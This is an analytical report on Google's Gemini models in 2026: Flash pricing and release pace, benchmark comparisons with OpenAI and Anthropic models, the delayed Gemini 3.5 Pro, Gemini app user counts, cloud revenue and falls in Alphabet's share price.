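| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | $1.50 | $9.00 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | $1.50 | $7.50 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | $0.75 | $3.75 | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | $0.75 | $3.75 | 73.7% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was more capable than its predecessor but much more expensive to use, because it needed more tokens and each cost three times as much. Willison compared what Artificial Analysis had paid to run its full set of benchmarks on each model. The benchmarks cost about $278 to run on Gemini 3 Flash and $892 on the old flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They cost about $1,552 on 3.5 Flash, 74% more than on 3.1 Pro, even though Flash was supposed to be the cheap model.

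Customers disagreed about whether the new Flash model was worth the money. Rodrigo Davies, a product manager at the design company Figma, praised its combination of speed and quality. Freddy Vega, who runs the Latin American education company Platzi, found it slower and more expensive than the previous Flash model, and his team switched to Anthropic's models. In May, Pichai acknowledged complaints about price, quality and usage limits, and said some quality problems would be easy to fix in post-training.

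When Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, it cut the price of output tokens by a sixth and reported that the model used 17% fewer of them on Artificial Analysis's tests. Together, these changes would lower a customer's bill for output tokens by about 31% for the same work. The new model also made fewer unwanted edits to code and was less likely to get stuck repeating the same steps. On the earnings call the next day, Pichai said Google had made this progress in six weeks, although the two releases were nine weeks apart.

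Gemini 3.7 Flash brought a larger improvement in coding at a much lower price. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* said the model planned more carefully, adapted better to obstacles and asked for clarification when necessary. Its score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 17% to 30.4%.

Google halved the price at least partly for commercial reasons, at a time when many customers were trying to control their spending on AI and turning to cheaper open models. The discount does not show that the new model was cheaper to run, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists the older 3.6 Flash at the same reduced price. Google DeepMind describes both prices as introductory and due to expire on 31 December 2026.

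Gemini 3.8 Flash kept the low price per token but did more work on each task. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says the model takes extra reasoning steps and calls tools repeatedly when a task is difficult. According to Shao, Artificial Analysis found that 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash at a high reasoning setting because it wrote 30% more tokens and took more turns. Google told developers who cared most about efficiency that they could choose a lower setting or stay with 3.7 Flash.

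Each Flash release raised the standard for 3.5 Pro. The earlier calculation gave a break-even success rate of 49% for a Pro model competing with 3.5 Flash at the old Pro price. Against 3.6 Flash, the figure rises to about 70%, assuming ten input tokens for every output token. After the August price cut, even a Pro model that never failed would have cost more per success than 3.7 Flash. Pro would then have been worth its price only for work that Flash could not do at all, or where a failed attempt was expensive for other reasons. There is no public evidence that Google made this calculation, but it shows how much harder the choice had become since May.

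### Why Google could revise Flash faster

Flash models take less computing capacity to modify than the larger Pro models, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Shao, so several research teams could test different approaches on Flash at the same time. As a hypothetical example, if an experiment on a Pro model needed five times as many chips as the same experiment on Flash, Google could use the chips for one Pro experiment to try five ideas on Flash and keep the best.

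The difference is especially important for agentic coding. Engineers improve an agent by having it attempt many long jobs and rewarding the attempts that pass the tests. One attempt may use hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each token costs more on a larger model. The engineers then have to run a similar set of jobs to find out whether the new version is better.

Google also learned from each Flash release. It said 3.6 Flash built on feedback from developers and customers who had used 3.5 Flash, and it credited developer feedback again for 3.7 Flash. Models in public use fail in ways their makers did not think to test, and users report those failures within days. Only employees and selected partners could test 3.5 Pro, so Google had far less of this information about it. The company said it hoped to use the algorithmic improvements behind 3.7 Flash in future models, so work on Flash could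 also help the Pro line.

Scarce computing capacity gave Google another reason to favour Flash, since a popular new Pro model would have needed a share of the same chips. Outside developers and businesses were putting about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's models in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and Pichai said that the company still could not meet demand. Google had already tightened usage limits in May, at the launch of 3.5 Flash, to avoid outages. In July it planned to rent capacity from other firms while it built more of its own.

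Demand also favoured the smaller models. Pichai called Flash the company's "workhorse" and said it offered the best balance of performance and cost. He cited customer service, which needs quick responses and good speech, and professional firms that need summaries and documents. Few of these jobs require the most capable model. Axios described the July releases as a portfolio for different kinds of work and budgets rather than a bet on a single flagship.

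These incentives explain the speed of the Flash releases better than they explain the absence of 3.5 Pro. Pichai told investors that Google allocated computing power first to developing frontier models, then to core products such as Search and to cloud customers. He also said Google wanted to offer the best models at every price, including the top. If he described the policy accurately, Google did not give up on high-end models to save chips. But the larger share for frontier development was going to Gemini 4, so 3.5 Pro had to compete for computing power with its successor as well as with Flash.

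### Agent loops that refine the models

Google said that "long-running agentic loops" had further accelerated the release of Gemini 3.8 Flash by repeatedly evaluating and refining the underlying models. This is a limited form of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI, which can then do the same. One of Cai's sources said Brin had been pushing for more resources for recursive self-improvement.

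Google's post does not explain how the loops work. In a typical system of this kind, an agent runs the current model on a set of tasks and examines the failures. It then proposes a change, such as new training examples or a different reward, and tests it in a small training run. If the changed model scores better, the agent keeps the change and repeats the process. Human researchers can choose the goals, check the results and decide what to release. It is unclear how much of this work was done by Google's agents and how much by its researchers.

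Google had made narrower claims before. According to Shao, the company used the term "self-improvement loop" in May for two agents that built and played a game, and in August it described three agents helping to train a robotics model. In September it applied the idea to the Gemini models themselves. In a post on X, Google DeepMind researcher Shunyu Yao called the new model a "giant leap" for recursive self-improvement.

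The release dates do not support such a strong description. The gap between Flash models fell from 63 days to 23 with 3.7 Flash, before Google had claimed that loops were refining its models, and then fell only slightly, to 20 days, with 3.8 Flash. Google may have used the loops earlier without announcing them, but in its post it presents them as one contribution among several. It attributes the gains in coding and reasoning to "a number of innovations", including demanding training in cybersecurity.

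The loops may also have helped Flash more than Pro. Shao raises the possibility that smaller models are easier to improve this way. There is good reason to think so, because an agent has to train and test a changed model on every pass through the loop. With a fixed supply of chips, it can make many more passes on a small model than on a large one.

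## How far Gemini trailed ChatGPT and Claude

When Google changed its AI leadership in August 2026, Axios reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had released models that significantly advanced the state of the art. Gemini trailed OpenAI's models in overall ability from late April onwards and Anthropic's as well by June, and it was far behind in agentic coding. The gap on the Intelligence Index was widest around the time of the leadership change, when Google's best model scored 11 points below Claude Opus 5. By early September, two new Flash models had narrowed that gap to four points. Gemini led on some tests during these months, mostly ones involving images or office work.

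### Two brief leads

Gemini 3 Pro entered the Intelligence Index in first place on 18 November 2025, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1. No Google language model had led the index before, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). It came first on five of the index's ten tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It scored 37% on that exam, more than ten percentage points above the previous record. It came second on two tests of agents.

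The lead lasted a few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. When Artificial Analysis revised the index in January, GPT-5.2 scored 50, Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, The Decoder reported. The revision replaced three tests and lowered the top score from 73 to 50, so scores are comparable only within the same version.

Google retook the lead on 19 February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives its score as 57, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5.2. It also had the best result on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of agentic coding. But even while it led the index, it was weaker at long practical work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) placed it behind two Claude models, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, an open model that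 anyone can download, on GDPval-AA, which gives agents realistic professional tasks.

OpenAI and Anthropic had caught up with Google by April, and on April 23 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took the lead with a score of 60. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 57. Google's second lead had lasted about nine weeks, including the weeks when it was shared. The three-point gap was not yet a serious problem, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still beat GPT-5.5 on three of the tests. It was also cheaper than Opus 4.7. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), running the whole index cost about $900 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $4,800 on Opus 4.7.

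### The summer on the Intelligence Index

The table gives the score of Google's best model and the best rival on dates when Artificial Analysis published comparable figures.

| Date | Google's best model | Best rival | Google's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | +3 |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (48) | GPT-5.2 (50) | −2 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (57) | Claude Opus 4.6 (53) | +4 |
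| 23 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (57) | GPT-5.5 (60) | −3 |
| 6 August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash (52) | Claude Opus 5 (63) | −11 |
| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (59) | Claude Opus 5 (63) | −4 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, did not change Google's position. It scored 55, nine points above the previous Flash model but two below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then three months old.

The gap grew in July because rivals released several strong models while Google's flagship stayed in testing. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot at 57 and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI at 54. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put the new Claude model first with 61, a point above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released that week, scored 52. By then Google trailed Moonshot and SpaceXAI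 as well as its usual rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index, which raised scores slightly and left Opus 5 first with 63. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists Gemini 3.6 Flash at 52, Gemini 3.7 Flash at 56 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 59. Gemini 3.6 Flash therefore trailed Opus 5 by 11 points. In September, Gemini 3.8 Flash trailed the leading model by at least four points, and possibly more if a newer rival had passed Opus 5 by then.

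Google's best model nevertheless ranked tenth in early September, Shao reported. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had passed every Google model that same week. Tenth place sounds worse than a four-point gap because many models had similar scores, so a model can drop several places by falling a point or two behind. In mid-July, the top three were within three points of each other, and four of the top ten had come out that month.

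The scores also depend on *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash at its highest setting matched GPT-5.6 Sol at its second-highest setting. It cost 58 cents per index task, the least of any model with that score. Opus 5 had cost $2.03 per task in July. At medium effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 57, the same as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's less expensive models, and cost slightly less. Among mid-priced models, Google did not appear to be behind in September.

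### Epoch AI's index and the Arena votes

The Intelligence Index reflects one company's choice of tests, so a second index is a useful check. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a model's general ability and gives more weight to harder tests. The scale is arbitrary, with OpenAI's GPT-5 set at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete with 50% success, measured by how long the tasks take people.

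This index also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first in November, but the lead was within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives it 153 points and first place among 147 models at release, while Opus 4.5 has 152. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an error range of 151.5 to 158.4, which includes Opus 4.5's score. GPT-5.2 took the lead 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, with 157 points.

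Google's second lead does not appear on Epoch AI's index, where Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third at release with 156, a point below GPT-5.2, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The two indexes disagree partly because they use different tests. Epoch AI's includes the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27%. A one-point gap is too small to prove that Google was behind in February, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was roughly level with two other models, so calling it "the leader" was too strong.

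By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160, ProPakistani reported. Gemini 3.5 Flash had entered in May at 155, ninth out of 188, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. That put Google's newest model two points below one that OpenAI had released five months earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro was five points behind Fable 5. By the old rule of thumb, that gap would mean Anthropic's model could manage tasks about twice as long, but the conversion is rough, and Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new results arrive.

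Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked ninth for text and tenth for web development in Arena's blind comparisons on 24 May, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 held the top three places in both rankings. People may prefer an answer for its style, so these votes are weak evidence about difficult reasoning. The web development result is still informative because Pichai had said Gemini was good at building a website's front end in one attempt.

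### Where Gemini 3.5 Flash won and lost

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026), published with the model's launch, gives scores on 12 tests for the new model, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Gemini beat both rivals on four tests, lost to both on four, and beat Opus 4.7 but lost to GPT-5.5 on the other four. By Google's count, its mid-priced model therefore beat Anthropic's on eight of the 12 tests but OpenAI's on only four.

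| Test | What it covers | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | Using software tools over several steps | 83.6% | 79.1% | 75.3% |
| Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | 57.9% | 51.5% | 51.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 83.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Reading complex charts | 84.2% | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Agentic coding | 55.1% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
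| GDPval-AA | Professional work (Elo rating) | 1656 | 1753 | 1769 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 40.2% | 46.9% | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 72.1% | 75.8% | 84.6% |

Google chose the tests and calculated some of the results itself. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) says the scores for MCP Atlas and Finance Agent came from outside leaderboards, which makes those two wins more convincing. Google ran its own model on the image and chart tests. It won the chart test by a tenth of a point, which is effectively a tie.

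Independent testing supports Gemini's lead on images. Artificial Analysis also measured 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on MMMU-Pro, the highest score it had recorded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second. Google had ranked first on that test in November and held the top three places in February. Gemini 3.5 Flash could also take in video and speech, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 accepted only text and images.

Gemini 3.5 Flash led on APEX-Agents-AA, which covers long tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It succeeded on its first attempt 47.1% of the time, while GPT-5.5 came second with 37.7%. This suggests that Google's problem was more with software than with agent work in general.

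Gemini did worse on GDPval-AA, though Google was improving quickly. The test ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. On the usual scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 1314 would give its work about a 7% chance of being preferred to GPT-5.5's. Gemini 3.5 Flash would win about 34% of the time.

### The coding gap in May

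The gap in agentic coding depended heavily on the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash was only 3.5 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, but 42 points behind on DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve published the same month. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives DeepSWE scores of 70% for GPT-5.5, 54% for Opus 4.7 and 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google later reported 37% for its model, perhaps at a different effort setting, which is still 33 points below GPT-5.5's score.

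DeepSWE has 113 tasks based on 91 open-source projects. One task is to extend the ABS programming language so that users can take every second or third item from a list, as well as a continuous stretch of it. A typical solution needs about 5.5 times as much code as one for SWE-Bench Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The agent works without internet access, and an automatic checker then tests whether the program behaves correctly, however the agent wrote it.

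Longer tasks probably explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks, since they give an agent more chances to go wrong. Gemini may also have benefited from familiar tasks or better software on the older test, SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. DeepSWE also runs every model through the same basic agent software, whereas Google used an internal version of its Antigravity software for its SWE-Bench Pro score.

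### Pichai's concessions

Pichai admitted the weakness before the DeepSWE results came out. The day after Gemini 3.5 Flash launched, he told Hard Fork that Google was at the frontier in some areas but "a bit behind at this moment" on agentic coding (*Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026). He also said there was "a gap to the frontier where others are" on longer work.

He was right about where Gemini was strong and weak, but "a bit behind" was generous for a model that solved fewer than half as many DeepSWE tasks as GPT-5.5. He also argued that the lead changes hands because the labs train their models on different schedules. Three months earlier, he said, people had thought nobody could catch Google, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had taken first place on the Intelligence Index at almost exactly that time. If the cycle had continued, the next Pro model should have put Google back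 in front that summer, but it never came out.

On the 22 July earnings call, Pichai said Google was still at the frontier on many attributes, but again named "coding and agentic coding" as an area where it needed to improve. Sophia and Cai, in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*, described his tone as unusually defensive.

His concession about coding understated how far Gemini trailed by then. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, about eight points higher than Google's new Flash model, and coding alone couldn't explain a gap that wide. Google was making progress, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had gained more than ten points on a coding benchmark. But rivals were improving too, and Anthropic released Opus 5 two days after the call.

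### Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE

In September, Google's small model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught up with Opus 5 on DeepSWE v1.1, an updated version of the same coding test. At their highest effort settings, each model passed about 74% of its runs, with overlapping error ranges, Shao reported. The update keeps the original tasks but checks the agent's finished code in a clean, separate environment and removes some unreliable tests.

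Epoch AI says each model attempts the full set of tasks four times, for a total of 452 runs if none fails for technical reasons. A score of 74% means about 334 successes. Gemini cost an average of $2.36 per attempt and Opus $11.84, so the full test would cost about $1,070 on Gemini and $5,350 on Opus. Including failed attempts, each success cost roughly $3.20 with Gemini and $16 with Opus.

Opus's price per token was about 6.7 times Gemini's, but its cost per attempt was only five times as high because Gemini used more tokens and took more steps to reach the same result. If Datacurve used Google's introductory half price, Gemini would cost $4.72 per attempt at Google's standard price, and Opus would cost about 2.5 times as much.

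For a company with many programming jobs like these, Gemini was the better buy. The result also shows that at least one Gemini model on sale in September was not far behind in agentic coding. Google matched Opus 5 on this test only 40 days after Opus 5 came out. In May, the leader had been more than 40 points ahead.

This does not show that Google had reached the frontier. Opus 5 may not have been the best model on DeepSWE, and Google said only that Gemini 3.8 Flash beat "most" larger frontier models on it. The leading models' scores had also been close for some time. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 70% (±4 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 67% (±6 points) in Datacurve's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026). With error ranges that wide, the test cannot reliably separate models a few points apart.

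Two models with equal scores, each failing a quarter of the runs, may still fail on different tasks, so a customer whose work resembles the tasks only Opus can do would have good reason to pay for it. Developers also don't usually work with DeepSWE's basic agent software. Anthropic sells Opus with its own coding tool, Claude Code, and the two together tied for first place in July on Artificial Analysis' separate ranking of coding agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also still at least four points behind on the broader Intelligence Index.

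### Models on sale and models in testing

Most of these summer comparisons set Google's Flash models against the largest models its rivals sold. Larger models normally have an advantage, so this was an unfair test of engineering skill, and Google did well to get so close with a smaller one. The comparisons did reflect what customers could buy, because Google had not released a new Pro model since February and anyone who wanted its best model in August had to use Flash.

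The public rankings are a weaker guide to what Google had inside the company, because they exclude models in private testing, such as Gemini 3.5 Pro, which partners were testing in July. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably had unreleased models too, so adding only Google's would not give a fair comparison either.

Gemini 3.5 Pro probably would not have closed the gap, since it was reportedly weak in Google's internal tests. Google was under pressure and would have had good reason to release it at once if it had matched Opus 5 in early August. By 2 September, Google's unreleased models were probably better than the rankings implied. It announced Gemini 4 Argon four weeks later, so it was almost certainly already testing a stronger model than the one in tenth place.

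## User numbers, cloud revenue and the reaction of investors

The Gemini app gained about 100 million monthly users between May and August 2026, while Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro and failed to deliver it. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter, far more than analysts expected. Alphabet's shares still fell sharply several times that summer, as investors worried about Google's position in coding, staff departures and spending.

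### The 950 million figure

Pichai told investors on 22 July that the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, and he and Hassabis both repeated the figure in their memos of 5 August. On 11 August Google announced that the app had passed 1 billion.

The figures in the table come from *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what's next* (Li, 2026), except for two that Google gave on earnings calls. The 650 million figure is from Pichai (2025), and the 750 million figure is from Google's *Q4 earnings call*.

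| Date | Monthly users | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 400 million | – |
| October 2025 | 650 million | about 45 million |
| February 2026 | 750 million | about 30 million |
| May 2026 | 900 million | about 45 million |
| 22 July 2026 | 950 million | about 25 million |
| 11 August 2026 | 1 billion | about 75 million |

The last two rates are unreliable because Google gives round numbers on dates it chooses. Together they suggest that the app grew by 11% in the twelve weeks after I/O, or about 36 million users a month. That is slower than in the spring but faster than in the previous winter, so the model's delay had no obvious effect on the user count.

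The figure appears to cover only the Gemini app on Android, iOS and the web, and to exclude people who use Gemini models inside other Google products. 9to5Google interpreted the October figure this way in *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search, is counted separately and had also passed 1 billion monthly users by July. Many people presumably use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

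Someone who asked one question in July also counts the same in the monthly figure as someone who used the app every day. Google has not published a daily number, but Pichai said daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users grew at most about 2.4-fold over that time, so the share of them who open the app on a typical day must have grown by at least a quarter. MENA Startup Digest's *Google's Gemini Reaches 950M Monthly Users, Nearing Billion-User Milestone* (2026) reports that the whole user base tripled, which confuses daily users with monthly users.

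### ChatGPT's weekly and monthly users

OpenAI usually reports weekly users. A weekly count is always stricter than a monthly one, because the monthly count also includes people who used ChatGPT that month but not that week.

ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The Information reported from company data that the number was close to 1 billion by 29 July. Two days later OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, but CTV News noted that this covered all its products, including its coding tool Codex. According to Sacra, an OpenAI product head said on 2 November that ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months earlier.

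The only monthly figure for ChatGPT is an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower, which calculated that it reached 1 billion monthly users in May, as reported in Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026). Airefs, in a compilation of chatbot statistics, puts Gemini "roughly on par" with ChatGPT in August because Gemini had a billion monthly users. But this compares Gemini's August count with one ChatGPT had reached three months earlier.

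ChatGPT had more users than Gemini by both weekly and monthly counts. In late July it had nearly a billion weekly users, so its monthly total must have been at least that high. Gemini had 950 million monthly users, and its weekly total must have been lower, though how much lower is unknown. If two thirds of Gemini's monthly users opened the app in a given week, it would have had about 630 million weekly users, far fewer than ChatGPT.

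Gemini grew faster than ChatGPT between February and late July. Its monthly users rose by 27%, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 11%. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but did not. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes this to a user backlash against GPT-5 and to stronger competition, and names Gemini among ChatGPT's main rivals. Sensor Tower put Gemini's share of the AI assistant market at 27.7% in the first half of 2026 and ChatGPT's at below 50%.

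In the autumn ChatGPT's user growth sped up again, with a 20% increase in two months. Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* that Pichai was still citing 1 billion users for Gemini on 28 October. Google may have been waiting to reach the next round number before updating the figure.

### How people come to the Gemini app

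A little over 100 million of the Gemini app's users, only about a tenth, were on Apple's iOS in August. Most of the rest must have come through Android or the web. Google controls Android and has been replacing its older voice assistant with Gemini on Android phones, so many people can start using the app without choosing it over a rival. Analysts quoted in *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings* (Sophia and Singh) saw this kind of consumer distribution as one of Google's main advantages in AI.

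Search also lets Google put a chatbot in front of people who came to look something up. The basic Gemini app is free, and Google has been paying to promote it. According to Alphabet, Google's sales and marketing costs rose by 18% in the second quarter, partly to support the Gemini app and Search.

Much of what people do with the Gemini app doesn't depend on having the strongest model for coding or long reasoning. In August 2026, users were making more than 150 million images a day, and 63% of them spoke to the app aloud. Google credited Nano Banana, an image model, with bringing in 23 million users in September 2025. The app was gaining about 45 million users a month at that time, before any Google language model had led the Intelligence Index. In *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026), The Decoder doubted that a frontier model mattered much for these everyday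 uses.

Distribution explains only part of the Gemini app's growth. iPhone owners have to seek the app out, and the analytics firm Appfigures estimates that they downloaded it more than 137 million times in the year to July. A weak product would have struggled to attract that many downloads on a competitor's phones, or to triple its daily use.

### Paying users

It is unclear how many people pay for Gemini. In February Google reported more than 325 million paid consumer subscriptions, up from 300 million in October, but the total includes YouTube Premium and Google One, which sells online storage as well as AI plans. Google had also sold more than 8 million seats of Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for workplaces. In July its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said demand for AI plans had driven growth at Google One, but she did not say how much those plans contributed to the $12.9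 billion that Alphabet earned that quarter from subscriptions, platforms and devices.

OpenAI is more open about this. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reports more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users in February. By December, over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, or about one in twelve, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. Even for the market leader, a chatbot's user count is a poor guide to its revenue, and estimating revenue from Google's count is harder still because that count is monthly.

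### Second-quarter results

Alphabet reported its results for April to June on 22 July.

| Measure | Second quarter of 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $119.8 billion | $116.9 billion expected |
| Growth in cloud revenue over a year | 82% | 64% expected |
| Cloud backlog | $514 billion | more than $50 billion lower a quarter earlier |
| Tokens through Google's model APIs | about 22 billion a minute | 16 billion a quarter earlier |
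| Planned capital spending for 2026 | $195–205 billion | $180–190 billion planned before |
| Free cash flow | −$5.9 billion | never negative since the 2004 stock market listing |

Google Cloud had revenue of $24.8 billion and an operating margin of 35.6%, up from 20.7% a year earlier. *Alphabet's 2Q26 Earnings*, an investor's newsletter (nikhs, 2026), reports that Google Cloud's larger competitors grew more slowly, Microsoft's Azure by about 40% and Amazon's AWS by about 28%, though the companies define their cloud businesses differently. Google Cloud's backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts had more than tripled since October, and Google expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years.

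Alphabet's earnings of $9.11 a share beat expectations by a wide margin, but net profit is less informative because most of it came from $98 billion of other income, chiefly paper gains on shares it owns in other companies. Operating margin, which excludes those gains, was 34%, below analysts' expectations, according to Kataria (2026) of S&P Global.

The token figure covers use by outside developers and businesses through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets their software send requests to Google's models. It had tripled from 7 billion tokens a minute in October. Some of that growth may come from models using more tokens for the same work, since Gemini 3.5 Flash used more than its predecessor on the same benchmarks. But the number of cloud customers that had each processed about a trillion tokens in a year also rose, from nearly 150 in October to nearly 500 in July.

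These results could not show the effect of the delay because the quarter ended on 30 June, before Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. The Longport column *Alphabet's Gemini 3.5 Pro Is Late and the Stock Is Slipping* said before the results came out that customers who signed cloud contracts in the spring did not appear to have been waiting for the new model. It warned that the demand behind those contracts would be harder to defend if Gemini fell a full generation behind.

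The third quarter is a better test of the delay's effect, because the flagship model was unavailable throughout. Cloud revenue grew by 103% to $30.7 billion, so the delay didn't stop businesses from spending more with Google. Google could still have lost contracts because of it that would have produced revenue later.

Cloud revenue is also an imperfect measure of demand for Gemini, because Google Cloud rents out computing power, sells security and data tools, and offers other companies' models alongside its own. It has multibillion-dollar agreements to supply its AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), to Meta and Anthropic. When a programmer chooses Anthropic's Claude over Gemini, Google may still earn something from the chips that run Claude.

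### What analysts asked on the call

Three of the first six analysts to speak on the July call asked about Google's models, and the other three asked about its spending, chips and computing capacity. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked about staying at the frontier, which led to Pichai's concession on coding. Anmuth also asked how Google planned to close the gap.

Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how Google could release models faster. He also questioned whether Flash was in the right part of the market, given how crowded the cheaper end had become. Pichai replied that Google wanted the best model at every price. Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked what would protect Google if every company ended up with equally capable models. Pichai answered that customers buy complete systems, such as those for security or data analysis, in which "the model is just an ingredient".

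That argument fits the cloud results, and it explains how Google could do well without the best model. It is less persuasive for coding agents, because programmers can switch between them fairly easily and notice at once when an agent breaks a program or gets stuck.

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked about the return on this investment and the budget for 2027. Ashkenazi said Google would keep investing as long as it saw attractive returns, and that spending would increase significantly in 2027. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked how Google divided its scarce computing power between Search, cloud customers and training new models.

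The newsletter by nikhs describes a brutal reaction among professional investors to Pichai's answer on coding. It also complains that he never came back to Anmuth's question, but the transcript shows that he did return to agentic coding and cited Flash's progress there. He did not explain why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late.

### Why the shares fell

The table lists the main falls in Alphabet's shares from June to October, with the news that preceded each one.

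| Date (2026) | News | Fall in the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Noam Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper leaving for rivals | about 5% |
| 16 July | Bloomberg's report that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule | 4.4% |
| 23 July | Second-quarter results and a higher spending plan | more than 7% |
| 5 August | New leadership at Google DeepMind; Jeff Dean's departure | about 5% |
| 29 October | Third-quarter results | nearly 13% |

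The clearest evidence that the delay itself worried investors comes from 16 July, when the shares closed at $354.64. Webull, a share-trading platform, explained that investors had seen the model as crucial to Google's position in selling AI to businesses. They already knew that Google had missed its June release date, but Bloomberg's report gave them reason to think that the model had a problem with coding, which would take longer to fix than a scheduling problem.

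A week later the shares fell more than 3% in after-hours trading following the earnings call, and more than 7% the next day, their worst day in over a year. In *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*, Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) attributed this to the higher spending plan and negative free cash flow, which is the cash left from running the business after capital spending. Alphabet's operations brought in $39.1 billion, but it spent $44.9 billion, mostly on servers and data centres. An index of seven large technology companies, including Alphabet, fell 4.8% that day as investors worried that the others would spend heavily too.

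Investors had also been uneasy because Alphabet had announced plans to raise about $85 billion by selling shares, and its debt had grown from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year. A delayed flagship model makes heavy spending look riskier, because part of the money is meant to pay for better models. Worries about the delay and about spending are hard to separate, but the timing and size of the July falls suggest that spending worried investors more.

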